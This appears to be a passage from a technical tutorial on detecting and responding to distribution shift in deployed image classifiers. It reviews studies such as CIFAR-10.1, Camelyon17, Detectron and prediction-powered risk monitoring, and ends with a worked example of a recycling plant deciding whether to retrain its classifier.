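The shifts in the ImageNet experiments came from altered images or from photographs that researchers chose because classifiers mishandled them. A natural shift comes from a change in where, when or how people take pictures, such as a different hospital, camera, region or season.

A change of hospital can bring a different scanner, older patients and more disease at once. If the detector raises an alarm, the experimenter can't tell which change caused it, and the detector may not raise one at a second hospital with the same new scanner.

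The experimenter also can't set the strength of a natural shift, only the share of images that come from the new circumstances. The source data often contain some of these images already, which weakens the shift. Suppose one group, such as a hospital, supplies a share $s$ of the source images and a share $t$ of the window. For a given output score, let $F_g$ be the cumulative curve of that group and $F_r$ the curve of all other images. If nothing changes within the groups, the source curve is $sF_g+(1-s)F_r$ and the window's curve is $tF_g+(1-t)F_r$. The largest gap between them is

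$$D = |t-s|\,\max_z|F_g(z)-F_r(z)|$$

If every image in the window comes from a hospital that supplied none of the source images, the gap between the window and the source is the full difference between the two groups. If that hospital supplied half of the source images, the gap is half as large and a KS test needs four times as many images to detect it. If it supplied 70%, the test needs about 11 times as many.

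### Build the test from groups of images

The experimenter needs labelled images with a record of where, when or with which device someone took them. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose a grouping that matches a change the deployed model could meet, such as hospital for a clinical model or month for a wildlife camera.
2. Split the data by patient, tissue slide or flight rather than by image, so that near-identical pictures don't end up on both sides of the comparison.
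3. To test for a new source of images, leave one group out of the training data and the reference set. To test for a change in the mix, keep every group in both and give one of them a larger share of the window.
4. Draw shifted windows from held-out images.
5. Draw control windows from held-out images of the source groups, in the same proportions as the reference set and with as many images per patient or slide as the shifted windows have.
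6. Run the detector on both kinds of window, and use the labels to measure how far accuracy falls.
7. Repeat the test with each group in turn as the target.

If the hospitals have different disease rates, the detector may be responding only to that difference. The experimenter can check this by drawing all the windows and the reference set with the same class proportions. If the detection rate stays high, the images within each class must differ between hospitals.

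The number of groups, such as hospitals, limits how precisely the test can estimate a detector's performance on new groups, however many windows the experimenter draws. If a detector catches the shift to all five hospitals tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of hospitals where it would catch the shift is about 48% to 100%.

### CIFAR-10.1, a shift that nobody intended

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to collect new test images without any shift. They wanted to know whether years of tuning against the same 10,000 test images had inflated reported accuracy.

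CIFAR-10's creators took its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class. The keywords had to match because the most common one for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so classifying a new set of ordinary airliners would have been a different task. One author picked about 9,000 unused pictures for these keywords, following the original labelling instructions, and another removed the doubtful ones. They then drew about 2,000 at random, keeping each keyword as common as in CIFAR-10, and replaced near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete, so classifiers' mistakes couldn't influence the selection as they had for ImageNet-A.

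Accuracy still fell on the new test images. The best of the 30 classifiers dropped from 97.1% to 93.0%, common ResNet and VGG networks from about 93% to 85%, and an older convolutional network from 88.5% to 77.5%. Retuning the training settings recovered only about 0.6 points. The classifiers' accuracy ranking hardly changed, and the more accurate ones generally lost less. Recht and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting to the old test images. They suspect that small differences between the two sets of images caused the drop, but it is unclear what those differences are.

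About 120 labelled images would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 93% to 85% nine times out of ten, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The two sets are much harder to tell apart without labels, and Recht and colleagues themselves found no significant difference when they tried a domain classifier.

### Deep kernels on CIFAR-10.1

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, did find a difference. A deep kernel compares features from a neural network $\phi$ as well as the images themselves:

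$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y))+\epsilon\right]q(x,y)$$

Here $\kappa$ measures how similar the features are, $q$ measures how similar the pixels are, and $\epsilon$ lies between zero and one. Because $\epsilon$ is positive, the kernel can in principle detect any difference between two distributions even if the network learns useless features.

Liu and colleagues split both samples into a training part and a test part. On the training part, they adjusted the network to maximise the squared MMD divided by the standard deviation of its estimate, a ratio that largely determines the test's power in big samples. They then ran a permutation test on the test part. They trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on 1,031 others from each, with these detection rates at a 5% significance level:

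| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| MMD with a deep kernel | 74% |
| Kernel averages compared at a few optimised points | 59% |
| Domain classifier, average score | 53% |
| Domain classifier, accuracy | 45% |
| MMD with an optimised Gaussian kernel | 32% |
| Smoothed frequency comparison | 17% |

The deep kernel used all 2,031 new images and still missed the difference about a quarter of the time. Within each of the ten repetitions, every test used the same 1,031 new images, so the rates don't show how much the result would vary with another collection. False alarms are unlikely to explain the result, because *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* measured a false-alarm rate of 4.6% for the deep kernel on this task, and between 4.8% and 6.3% for seven other tests.

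Different features can make the same comparison much easier, although *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) still describes it as challenging. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) compared 1,500 CIFAR-10.1 images with 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images, using features from a network trained to place similar images close together. Its worst kernel separated the sets by 2.2 standard deviations, and the others separated them by more than ten. With those features, a window of a few hundred images would probably be enough to detect the shift. The larger reference set also helped, giving an effective sample size of 1,275, compared with 516 in Liu and colleagues' test.

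None of these experiments used the softmax outputs of a deployed classifier, so they don't show whether the 2019 ranking holds on CIFAR-10.1. The top score of a ten-class classifier lies between 0.1 and 1, so if its average fell by 0.08, in step with accuracy, the cumulative distributions of the score before and after the shift would differ by at least 0.089 at some point. By a rough calculation, a single KS test with 10,000 reference images and a window of 240 would detect a gap of that size about half the time. But classifiers often stay too confident on images they get wrong, so the real gap could be smaller and the window needed could be larger.

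### One hospital out of five

Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which prepare and stain their samples differently. In *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023) used a version cut into patches of 96 × 96 pixels, which appears to be the one in WILDS, a public collection of datasets for studying natural shifts. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect tumours in patches from all five hospitals, then drew windows of patches from one hospital at a time. The classifier's accuracy on the test patches was 86.0% overall, 75.9% at one hospital and 92.6% at another.

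A domain classifier detected the shifts very reliably, and a deep kernel did well with about 50 patches or more. KS tests on the tumour classifier's softmax outputs detected far fewer shifts, and their detection rate varied widely between hospitals. False-alarm rates stayed close to 5%.

This reverses the 2019 ranking, in which KS tests on softmax outputs caught 47% of shifts with 100 images and the domain classifier caught 21%. The use of medical images can't fully explain the reversal, because Koch and colleagues found the same order on MNIST. In that experiment, a rectangle covered part of the digit in half of the source images and all of the target images. The domain classifier and the deep kernel detected the shift reliably with 100 images, while the KS tests had a low detection rate even with 500.

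The design accounts for much of the difference in results. Half of the source digits were already covered, so the gap between the two samples' score curves was only half the difference between the curves for covered and uncovered digits. With 500 images in each sample, the ten KS tests needed a gap of 0.109, so the curves for covered and uncovered digits would have had to differ by 0.22. With 10,000 reference images, a difference of 0.16 would have been enough. The domain classifier and the deep kernel had also learned from a large separate set of shifted images before the test began, whereas in 2019 the domain classifier had only half of the window to learn from.

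The Camelyon17 result covers one WILDS dataset, so it can't show how output-based detectors perform on the collection's satellite or wildlife-camera images. It is based on 50 tissue slides, divided among five hospitals and three parts of the data. Koch and colleagues kept the test slides out of training, but that leaves few test slides per hospital. A random draw mixes patches from those slides, whereas in a laboratory all the patches in a window might come from one slide.

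### Count the images that train the detector

In 2024, Koch and colleagues varied the amount of training data for the detectors. They used 130,486 retinal photographs and a ResNet-50 that grades diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. The table shows how much this changes detection rates, in per cent, for windows of 100 images. "All" means all the suitable images in the 2023 study's training data, which for the women-only shift included 46,684 photographs of women. The other columns come from the 2024 study, with 1,000 training images from the source and 1,000 from the target.

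| Images in the window | Domain classifier, all | Domain classifier, 1,000 | Deep kernel, all | Deep kernel, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lowest usable quality | 100 | 81 | 22 | 15 |
| Only patients with other eye diseases | 100 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Only women | 78 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

The domain classifier needs far more deployment data than its window size suggests. It used 1,100 target images to detect the drop in quality 81% of the time, and it needed 30,000 training images and a window of 500 to detect the change in patients' sex about as often.

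KS tests on the grading model's softmax outputs need no training images from the target. With a window of 100 images, they detected the shift towards patients with other eye diseases every time. The domain classifier did too, but only after training on 500 more target images. To detect the shift to photographs too poor to grade, which were absent from the source data, the KS tests needed about 50 target images in total, the domain classifier about 150 and the deep kernel about 300. The KS tests, which had performed best in the 2019 comparison, still needed the fewest target images for these two shifts.

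Both shifts plausibly affect the model's predictions. Among patients with other eye diseases, for example, its sensitivity for referable disease rose from 66% to 82% while specificity fell from 98% to 96%, so it was more likely to report disease. The KS tests failed on the women-only shift, where the predictions changed little.

All the detectors more easily detected a window of patients from an ethnic group that was rare in the source data. Koch and colleagues suggest that such groups resemble images from outside the source distribution. A simpler explanation, which follows from the mixture formula, is that a group differs less from the source data when it makes up more of that data. Latin American patients supplied 70% of the source images and African patients 8%, so even if both groups differed equally from everyone else, a KS test would need about nine times as many images to detect the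 Latin American window as the African one.

False-alarm rates were again near 5% on random windows, but they might be higher at a clinic that tests its patients in order of arrival. The dataset has about four photographs per patient, and a clinic's window would usually contain all four, while a random window seldom does. Photographs of the same patient are correlated, which raises the false-alarm rate.

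### Outputs or image features on X-rays and mammograms

Roschewitz and colleagues found that MMD tests outperformed KS tests on softmax outputs at detecting changes of scanner and patients' sex. This seems to contradict Koch and colleagues' results, but the two groups used different versions of MMD. Koch and colleagues used a deep kernel that had to learn its features from each shift, on retinal photographs reduced to 96 × 96 pixels, while Roschewitz and colleagues took features from a pretrained network.

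The researchers created shifts by changing the proportion of images from each of two X-ray scanners, six mammography scanners or three collections of retinal photographs. For X-rays, they compared 2,000 reference images with windows of 100 to 1,000 images, and repeated the comparison 200 times for each setting. With 1,000 images, tests using features from networks trained without labels detected every change in the proportion of women, while the output-based test still missed nearly all of them.

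The mixture formula helps to explain this failure. When the share of women fell from 44% to 25%, a score curve could move by at most 0.19 times the gap between women's and men's curves. With 2,000 reference images and a window of 1,000, KS tests on the pneumonia model's two scores flag a shift only when the reference and window curves differ by at least 0.057. Women's and men's curves would therefore have to differ by 0.30, which is unlikely if the model treats both sexes alike. With a window of 250, they would have to differ by 0.52.

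The output-based test was still the best for detecting changes in disease prevalence, so the 2019 ranking held for shifts that changed the model's predictions but not for those that had little effect on them. With 1,000 images, the two detectors together caught nearly every kind of shift more than 80% of the time, with false alarms near 5% on most datasets.

### Identify the kind of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues also used the two detectors to name the kind of shift. After an alarm, their procedure works as follows:

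1. Estimate the window's class proportions from the model's outputs.
2. Resample the reference set to match these proportions.
3. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ significantly, attribute the alarm to prevalence alone.
4. If the features still differ, conclude that the images have changed. Then compare the outputs. If they differed before the resampling but not after it, conclude that prevalence has changed as well.

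The procedure gave the right answer for changes in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% of the time with 1,000. It was right for changes of scanner or collection 89% of the time with 500 images. When both kinds of shift occurred together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images, but only about 75% to 79% of the time on the larger X-ray dataset and the mammograms.

The procedure can go wrong at two steps. In step 3, a difference can lose its significance because the window is too small, so a mild scanner change may be mistaken for a change in prevalence. In step 4, a scanner change can affect the outputs as an outbreak would, as in the clinic example. Step 1 then estimates a higher prevalence, and resampling may make the outputs agree again. The procedure would report a change in both the images and prevalence, although only the images had changed. The published accuracies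 suggest that this was uncommon in these datasets, but another model's scores could respond differently to a new scanner.

### Aerial photographs from other collections

Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on RESISC45, a collection of aerial scenes, and tested them on two other collections, AID and UC Merced. They kept only the classes that the collections share. All the networks lost accuracy, but the larger ones lost less. On UC Merced, ResNet-18 lost about 14 points, ResNet-50 lost 10, and a vision transformer lost 7. The losses on AID were between 5 and 9 points.

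The study's window tests compared embeddings rather than softmax outputs, so they can't confirm or refute the 2019 result for outputs. Most of the tests needed more than 16 images to detect the shift to UC Merced reliably. One test that compares histograms by Hellinger distance had a low detection rate in small windows. KS tests have a high threshold here too. With a very large reference set and the Bonferroni correction for the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 embedding, they need a gap of 0.56 with 16 images and 0.28 with 64.

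The per-image methods gave an answer within 0.1 to 4 milliseconds, without waiting for a window to fill. But if their scores on shifted and unshifted images follow normal distributions with equal variance, a single image would reveal the shift only about 21% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about 96% for the average score of 16 independent images.

The study can't rank the window tests reliably without false-alarm rates from unshifted RESISC45 windows. The collections may also differ in ways unrelated to the landscape, such as image resolution or file compression. Resizing and compressing all the images in the same way before the test could reduce this problem.

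### Features from outside the monitored model

A supplier may withhold the model's embeddings, so the owner has to get image features from another network. Piano, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10, MNIST and synthetic invoices. The shifts were simulated alterations, so the experiment says little about natural shifts, but it does compare a model's own features with outside ones. They measured the Hellinger distance between a reference window and windows of 1,000 images, and altered between none and all of the images. The table gives the AUROC with 10% of the images altered, then with 20%:

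| Alteration | Monitored model's own features | Separate ResNet-18 | Separate autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.89 |
| MNIST, coloured digits | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Invoices, coloured background | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| Invoices, picture in background | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.82 |

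Piano and colleagues did not test softmax outputs or report a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, so their results can't confirm the 2019 ranking either. They conclude that all the alterations are detectable once more than 20% of the images are altered. That is roughly true for the outside networks, but the invoice model's own features had an AUROC of only 0.61 for background pictures with 30% of images altered, and 0.76 with 50%. The outside networks were therefore more sensitive to a change that, according to earlier work by the same group, barely affects the invoice model's performance. Piano and colleagues suspect that the model suppresses the background pictures internally.

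## Decide whether an alarm matters and keep monitoring

A detector is right to raise an alarm when invoices have new background pictures, because the images have changed. But if the model ignores backgrounds, its owner has nothing to fix. A low p-value doesn't show how many more mistakes the model makes.

To judge whether a shift is harmful, the owner has to choose a tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a shift as harmful when the model's average loss exceeds its average loss on source data by more than a fixed amount. If the loss is one for a mistake and zero for a correct answer, the average loss is the error rate. An owner whose model makes 7% errors on source images and who tolerates five more percentage points would act when the error rate passes 12%. A statistical test can't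 determine the tolerance, because it depends on how serious mistakes are.

### Significant differences can be harmless

Suppose a photo service sorts images into ten classes and compares a reference set of a million images with a window of a million new ones. KS tests on the softmax outputs would raise an alarm if the two cumulative curves for any class differed by 0.0024. If a new phone supplies 0.5% of the window and moves one class's curve by 0.004, the detector will almost always raise an alarm. Yet accuracy can't have fallen by more than half a percentage point, because the other 99.5% of the images are the same kind as before.

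A harmless shift can also be large. When Rabanser and colleagues tested their COIL-100 classifier only on unfamiliar viewing angles, the detectors raised an alarm but accuracy didn't suffer. The researchers concluded that the classifier was safe to deploy on the new views. That conclusion may not hold for other objects or classifiers. For example, a model that tells cars apart by their front grilles might fail on photographs taken from behind.

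*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives a simpler case. A small network still classifies nearly all MNIST digits correctly after their corners are blacked out, probably because it had learned to ignore the corners.

The same thesis describes a harmful shift that an owner might have missed by only comparing histograms of each variable. Ginsberg trained a model on heart-disease records from Cleveland and Hungary and applied it to patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Each of the nine variables had a similar-looking distribution in both groups, but the model's AUROC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

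### Label the images that look most foreign

True labels can show whether a shift has harmed a model's accuracy, but labeling costs money, so Rabanser and colleagues looked for a way to use few labels. They took the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigned to the target data, obtained their true labels and checked the deployed model's predictions against them. They called the shift harmful if the model's accuracy on these images fell below a limit set by the user.

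This heuristic separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments. It classified the medium geometric changes on MNIST as harmful and the difference between MNIST's official training and test sets as harmless. They report that it needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than images, or 10 to 100 labels for a window of 10,000 images.

They also say that those few labels approximate accuracy on the target well, which is doubtful when only part of the window has changed. Suppose a fault blurs 10% of the images, and the model gets 50% of the blurred images and 95% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 90.5%. But if the domain classifier works well, its top 100 images are all blurred, and their labels give an estimate of about 50%.

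The selection can also hide a drop in accuracy. If half of the images have a new coloured border that the model ignores, and a tenth are slightly out of focus, the domain classifier may rank the bordered images first. The owner would then label 100 images that the model handles well and miss the errors on the blurred ones. A random sample avoids both problems, so it gives a better estimate of accuracy.

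### Estimate accuracy from confidence scores

Without any labels, the owner can try to read accuracy from the model's own scores. If the model is calibrated, so that its scores match how often it is right, its accuracy on a window of $m$ images is about equal to its average top score:

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_c s_c(x_i)$$

Here $s_c(x_i)$ is the softmax score of class $c$ for image $x_i$. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods and mentions a related one, which fits the link between confidence and accuracy on labelled reference data. For example, if the model is right on 93% of reference images, the owner finds the threshold that the top softmax score exceeds on 93% of them. If the top score exceeds that threshold on only 86% of the window's images, the estimated accuracy is 86%.

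Both versions are reliable only if the link between confidence and accuracy stays the same after the shift, and calibration on source images doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives every image a top score of 0.90. Half of the source images are taken during the day, when it is right 95% of the time, and half at night, when it is right 85% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the source. In a window of night images, the estimated accuracy is still 90%, but the true accuracy is 85%. This error can occur even under pure covariate shift, where the relationship between images and labels doesn't change.

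Label shift breaks calibration more directly. In the earlier outbreak example, the share of flagged patients who had pneumonia rose from 15% to 53%. A score of 0.15 that was correct before the outbreak would be far too low during it. The owner can correct the scores first if only the class proportions have changed, but they need evidence for that assumption.

The owner can't check the assumption on the unlabelled window itself. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that the false-alarm guarantee of monitoring without labels depends on calibration assumptions that are difficult to validate. An estimate from confidence is therefore best used to decide which windows to label first.

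### Train classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, proposed Detectron, which tests for harm more directly. It searches for other classifiers that fit the source data as well as the deployed model does but give different answers on the window. If such classifiers are easy to find, the source data don't determine the right answers on the window, and the deployed model's answers there depend partly on chance.

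The disagreement test works as follows in Ginsberg's account of the CIFAR-10 experiment:

1. Take a sample of unseen source images, as large as the planned window.
2. Train five classifiers to agree with the deployed model on its training and validation data but to disagree with it on the sample.
3. Count the images in the sample on which they disagree with the deployed model.
4. Repeat this 100 times with new samples and random seeds, and set the threshold so that 95% of the counts fall below it.
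5. Train five classifiers in the same way on the deployment window, and raise an alarm if they disagree on more images than the threshold.

A second version compares the entropies of the trained classifiers' outputs with a KS test and again sets the threshold from the source runs. In both versions, the owner measures the false-alarm rate directly instead of relying on a formula.

Step 2 needs a loss that keeps training stable, such as the one Ginsberg uses. Simply rewarding a low score for the deployed model's class makes training unstable, because the reward grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Training must also stop early, because a large network eventually learns to disagree with the deployed model on nearly every image, shifted or not. With samples of 100 images, the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 was largest after about 50 training batches, and ten batches were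 enough to separate the two almost perfectly.

The type of classifier also matters. A linear model may be too inflexible to disagree on anything while fitting the source data. A very flexible one can disagree on images close to the source, so it may flag changes that the deployed model handles well.

On CIFAR-10.1, the recollected test set on which common networks lose about eight points of accuracy, Ginsberg and colleagues report these detection rates at a 5% significance level:

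| Images in the window | Disagreement test | Entropy test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 35% |
| 20 | 54% | 56% |
| 50 | 83% | 92% |

The margins are three to five percentage points. The deep kernel in the 2020 study reached only 74%, even with all 2,031 new images. Detectron can work with far fewer images because it also uses the labelled source data and the deployed model.

Ginsberg also tested shifts in Camelyon17, where the source patches came from three hospitals and the target patches from another, and in the heart-disease records described above. On the heart-disease records, the entropy test detected more shifts than all the comparison methods at every window size. Overall, the thesis reports the largest advantages in small windows, with as few as ten examples.

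Detectron's alarms still don't measure lost accuracy. Even with true labels for all 50 images, a test at the 5% level would detect a fall in accuracy from 93% to 85% only about half of the time. Detectron detects the shift 83% to 92% of the time, so it must also respond to differences between the two sets that don't cause mistakes. This is useful for early warning, but some of its alarms will be about harmless shifts. Detectron can also miss a harmful shift if every classifier that fits the source data relies on the same misleading clue, such as a hospital's stamp on the X-ray, because the classifiers will then make the same mistakes and rarely disagree.

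The method requires much more access than a KS test on outputs. It needs the labelled training data, the deployed model's predictions on that data, and the means to train similar models. The CIFAR-10 setup took 500 short training runs to set the threshold and five more for each window, and changing the window size requires a new threshold. A clinic that buys predictions from an online service could not use the method.

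In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) try to reduce computation by training a generative model that produces a classifier's weights in one pass, instead of training each classifier from scratch. They report that their method outperforms its closest comparable baseline at detecting harmful shifts.

### Test every day without a monthly false alarm

All the tests so far judge one window. An owner who runs a test at the 5% level every day for 30 days has a much higher chance of a false alarm somewhere in the month. If the windows are independent and nothing has changed, it is

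$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

or 79%. One solution is to divide the 5% by 30 and test each day at 0.17%. For ten KS tests, this raises the number of images needed to detect a given gap by about 57%. It works only for a fixed number of days, though, and the owner of a deployed model rarely knows when monitoring will end.

Sequential tests remove the need for an end date by accumulating evidence. One way to build such a test is to bet against the assumption that nothing has changed. The owner opens an imaginary account with one unit and each day stakes 20% of it on the daily test raising an alarm. Without a shift this happens on 5% of days, so a fair bet pays 20 times the stake. After a daily alarm, the account is multiplied by $0.8+0.2\times20=4.8$, and after a quiet day by 0.8. If nothing has changed, the expected factor is

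$$0.05\times4.8+0.95\times0.8=1$$

so the account doesn't grow on average. The owner takes action only when it reaches 20. A fair game that starts at one can reach 20 with a probability of at most one in 20, however long it lasts. If it could do so more often, a player who stopped at 20 would make a profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow.

Here is how the account could develop over five days:

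| Day | Daily test | Account at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet | 0.80 |
| 2 | Alarm | 3.84 |
| 3 | Quiet | 3.07 |
| 4 | Alarm | 14.7 |
| 5 | Alarm | 70.8 |

An owner who acted on single tests would have intervened on day 2. The account doesn't reach 20 until day 5, but its overall false-alarm rate is 5%, compared with 79% a month for single tests.

The delay depends on the strength of the shift. If the daily test detects the shift half the time, the owner waits two days on average for the first daily alarm, but between five and six days for the account to reach 20. Ten quiet days shrink the account to 0.11, and a shift that starts then takes about nine days to detect. With smaller stakes, the account loses less in quiet periods but grows more slowly afterwards. The owner could open a new account each month, but each account would then have its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

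The bet is fair only if the daily false-alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever happened on earlier days. An unrepresentative reference set breaks this condition. With the earlier reference set, which had too many cats, the false-alarm rate was 21%, so the account would grow by about 60% a day on average even without a shift. Kuang and Xia's rank-based detector avoids this particular problem.

### Monitor the error rate with a few labels

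A sequential test on outputs can still raise an alarm over a harmless shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore monitor the error rate itself. Their starting point is supervised risk monitoring, a 2022 method that needs labels for every image it uses. The owner calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the source error rate. During deployment, they update a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began, and raise an alarm when

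$$L_t > U_0+\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability. The owner can therefore check it after every image without inflating the false-alarm rate.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring also uses unlabelled images. A second model gives them provisional labels, and a small number of true labels are used to correct for its errors. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on the unlabelled images is 12% when measured against the provisional labels. On the labelled images, its error rate is 11% against the provisional labels but 15% against the true labels. The provisional labels therefore understate the error rate by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 16%.

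This correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, so the false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about calibration. A poor second model can still slow detection, because the combined estimate has a wider possible range that the confidence bounds must allow for. Zhang and colleagues use past data to adjust the weight of the provisional labels.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images. The deployed model was a ResNet-32 and a much deeper ResNet supplied the provisional labels. Gaussian noise gradually increased from none to the second of three levels. Each time step brought one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600, and the methods raised their alarms at these times:

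| Method | Alarm | True labels used by then |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered monitoring | about step 760 | about 760 |
| Supervised monitoring | about step 800 | about 800 |
| Monitoring without labels | none in the period tested | 0 |

The unlabelled images shortened the delay between the limit and the alarm from about 200 steps to 160. When the deployed model provided its own provisional labels and the researchers measured squared error, the two alarms came at about steps 760 and 790. These gains are modest for some 11,400 extra images, but unlabelled images cost little to collect.

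The experiment allowed a false-alarm probability of 25% over the whole period, which many owners would find too high. In Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula for a shift that is present from the start, the delay is proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the part of the false-alarm budget assigned to deployment data. They set $\delta$ to 0.20, and lowering it to 0.04 would double the delay if the other settings stayed the same.

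The method also monitors the average error rate since deployment, so a long period with few errors delays an alarm. Suppose a model runs for 1,000 steps with 7% errors, and then a broken lens raises the rate to 30%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the average takes another 278 steps to pass the limit, even if the owner knows every label. A clinic that has to notice a sudden failure would do better to monitor recent errors.

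### Reproduce the shift on labelled data

If the owner knows what has changed, they may be able to measure its effect without new labels. Leest and colleagues call this counterfactual model testing. They distinguish two sources of shift. The population may have changed, or the data pipeline may have begun to record the same population differently. Their procedure is as follows:

1. Use the pipeline's records to identify faults, such as a failed lookup that leaves fields empty.
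2. Apply the same faults, at the same rate, to labelled reference data.
3. Give the reference records weights so that they match the current population on variables that the faults haven't affected.
4. Run the deployed model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.
5. To find out what a repair is worth, undo one fault and repeat the comparison.

One of their examples shows why the source of a shift matters. A model predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If customers listen less, more of them will cancel. If a software fault replaces half of the listening figures with zeros, the recorded data shift in much the same direction, but customers are no more likely to cancel. Reweighting alone estimated the model's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, with an error of 0.01 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. In the second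 case, this was worse than assuming that nothing had changed, which gave an error of 0.09.

Reproducing both sources usually gave the best estimates. On twelve public tables with missing values added, the average error in estimated accuracy was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reweighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. The researchers created the faults themselves and assumed that the owner had identified them. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the procedure missed a sharp drop in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled from the week before. Reweighting relies on similar customers still behaving the same way.

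The tests also showed which repairs would help most. In week 6 of the same example, a lookup failed for a large share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. The most useful repair would have been to correct a different table, of payment types.

Image pipelines have similar faults. If a hospital's new software compresses its X-rays more strongly, the clinic can compress its labelled reference images to the same degree and measure the model's accuracy on them. A new scanner's effects would be harder to reproduce, because the clinic may not know everything the scanner does differently.

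### What these methods have been tested on

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from small images or from data that aren't images at all:

| Method | Image data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the most foreign images | MNIST, CIFAR-10, COIL-100 | – |
| Detectron | CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 patches | Heart-disease records |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | CIFAR-10-C | Language-model answers, simulated radio signals |
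| Counterfactual model testing | – | Tables on customers, loans, trips and other subjects |

Of these tests, Zhang and colleagues' language-model test differs most from those on small images. They monitored a two-billion-parameter model as its questions became harder. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for supervised monitoring. The average alarm time fell from 509 steps with the weakest second model to 450 with the strongest. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

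None of these experiments used ImageNet. The guarantee of prediction-powered monitoring should still hold there, because the method works with errors and doesn't depend on image size or the number of classes. How much time it saves would depend on the second model. Detectron's performance is harder to predict because, with a thousand classes, many images have several plausible labels. The classifiers it trains might easily disagree on source images too, which would make a shift harder to detect.

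### From alarm to action

Suppose a recycling plant uses a camera and a classifier to sort items into ten materials. The classifier is right on 93% of reference images. The plant has decided in advance to retrain it if accuracy falls below 88% and to withdraw it if accuracy falls below 75%. The detector then raises an alarm on a window of 600 images.

The staff first check the data pipeline. They run 1,000 stored reference images through the live system and compare the outputs with those saved earlier. If the outputs differ, someone has changed the model or the code that prepares the images, and the staff can fix that first. Here the outputs match, so they check the new image files for changes in size, colour or compression, and the camera for dirt, but find no problems.

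Next, they draw 100 images at random from the window and label them by hand. They may have to label a second batch and analyze the data again, so they use 97.5% confidence intervals instead of 95%. The model is right on 84 of the 100 images, which gives an interval of 74% to 91%, compatible with all three decisions. If it had been right on 97, the interval would have been 90% to 99%, and the plant could have kept the model.

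They label 300 more images. The model is right on 332 of the 400 labeled so far, or 83%, with an interval of 78% to 87%. The whole interval lies between the two limits, so the plant retrains the model. The average top score in the window was 0.92, so estimating accuracy from confidence would have led the plant to keep the model unchanged.

If the labelled sample shows that the old model makes most of its mistakes on the items it is least confident about, workers sort those items until the new model is ready. The staff use 250 of the new labels for training and hold back 150 to test the retrained model. They also need to store new reference outputs and set a new alarm threshold, because the retrained model will give different scores even on the old images.

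The clinic with 1% pneumonia would need a different sample, because 400 random X-rays would include only about four from sick patients, too few to measure sensitivity. The missed cases are among the patients the model cleared. If the faint new strain from the earlier example lowered sensitivity from 90% to 40%, a thousand of those patients' X-rays would include about six missed cases instead of one. Radiologists would have to read all thousand to find them, and the clinic might reasonably withdraw the model while they do.
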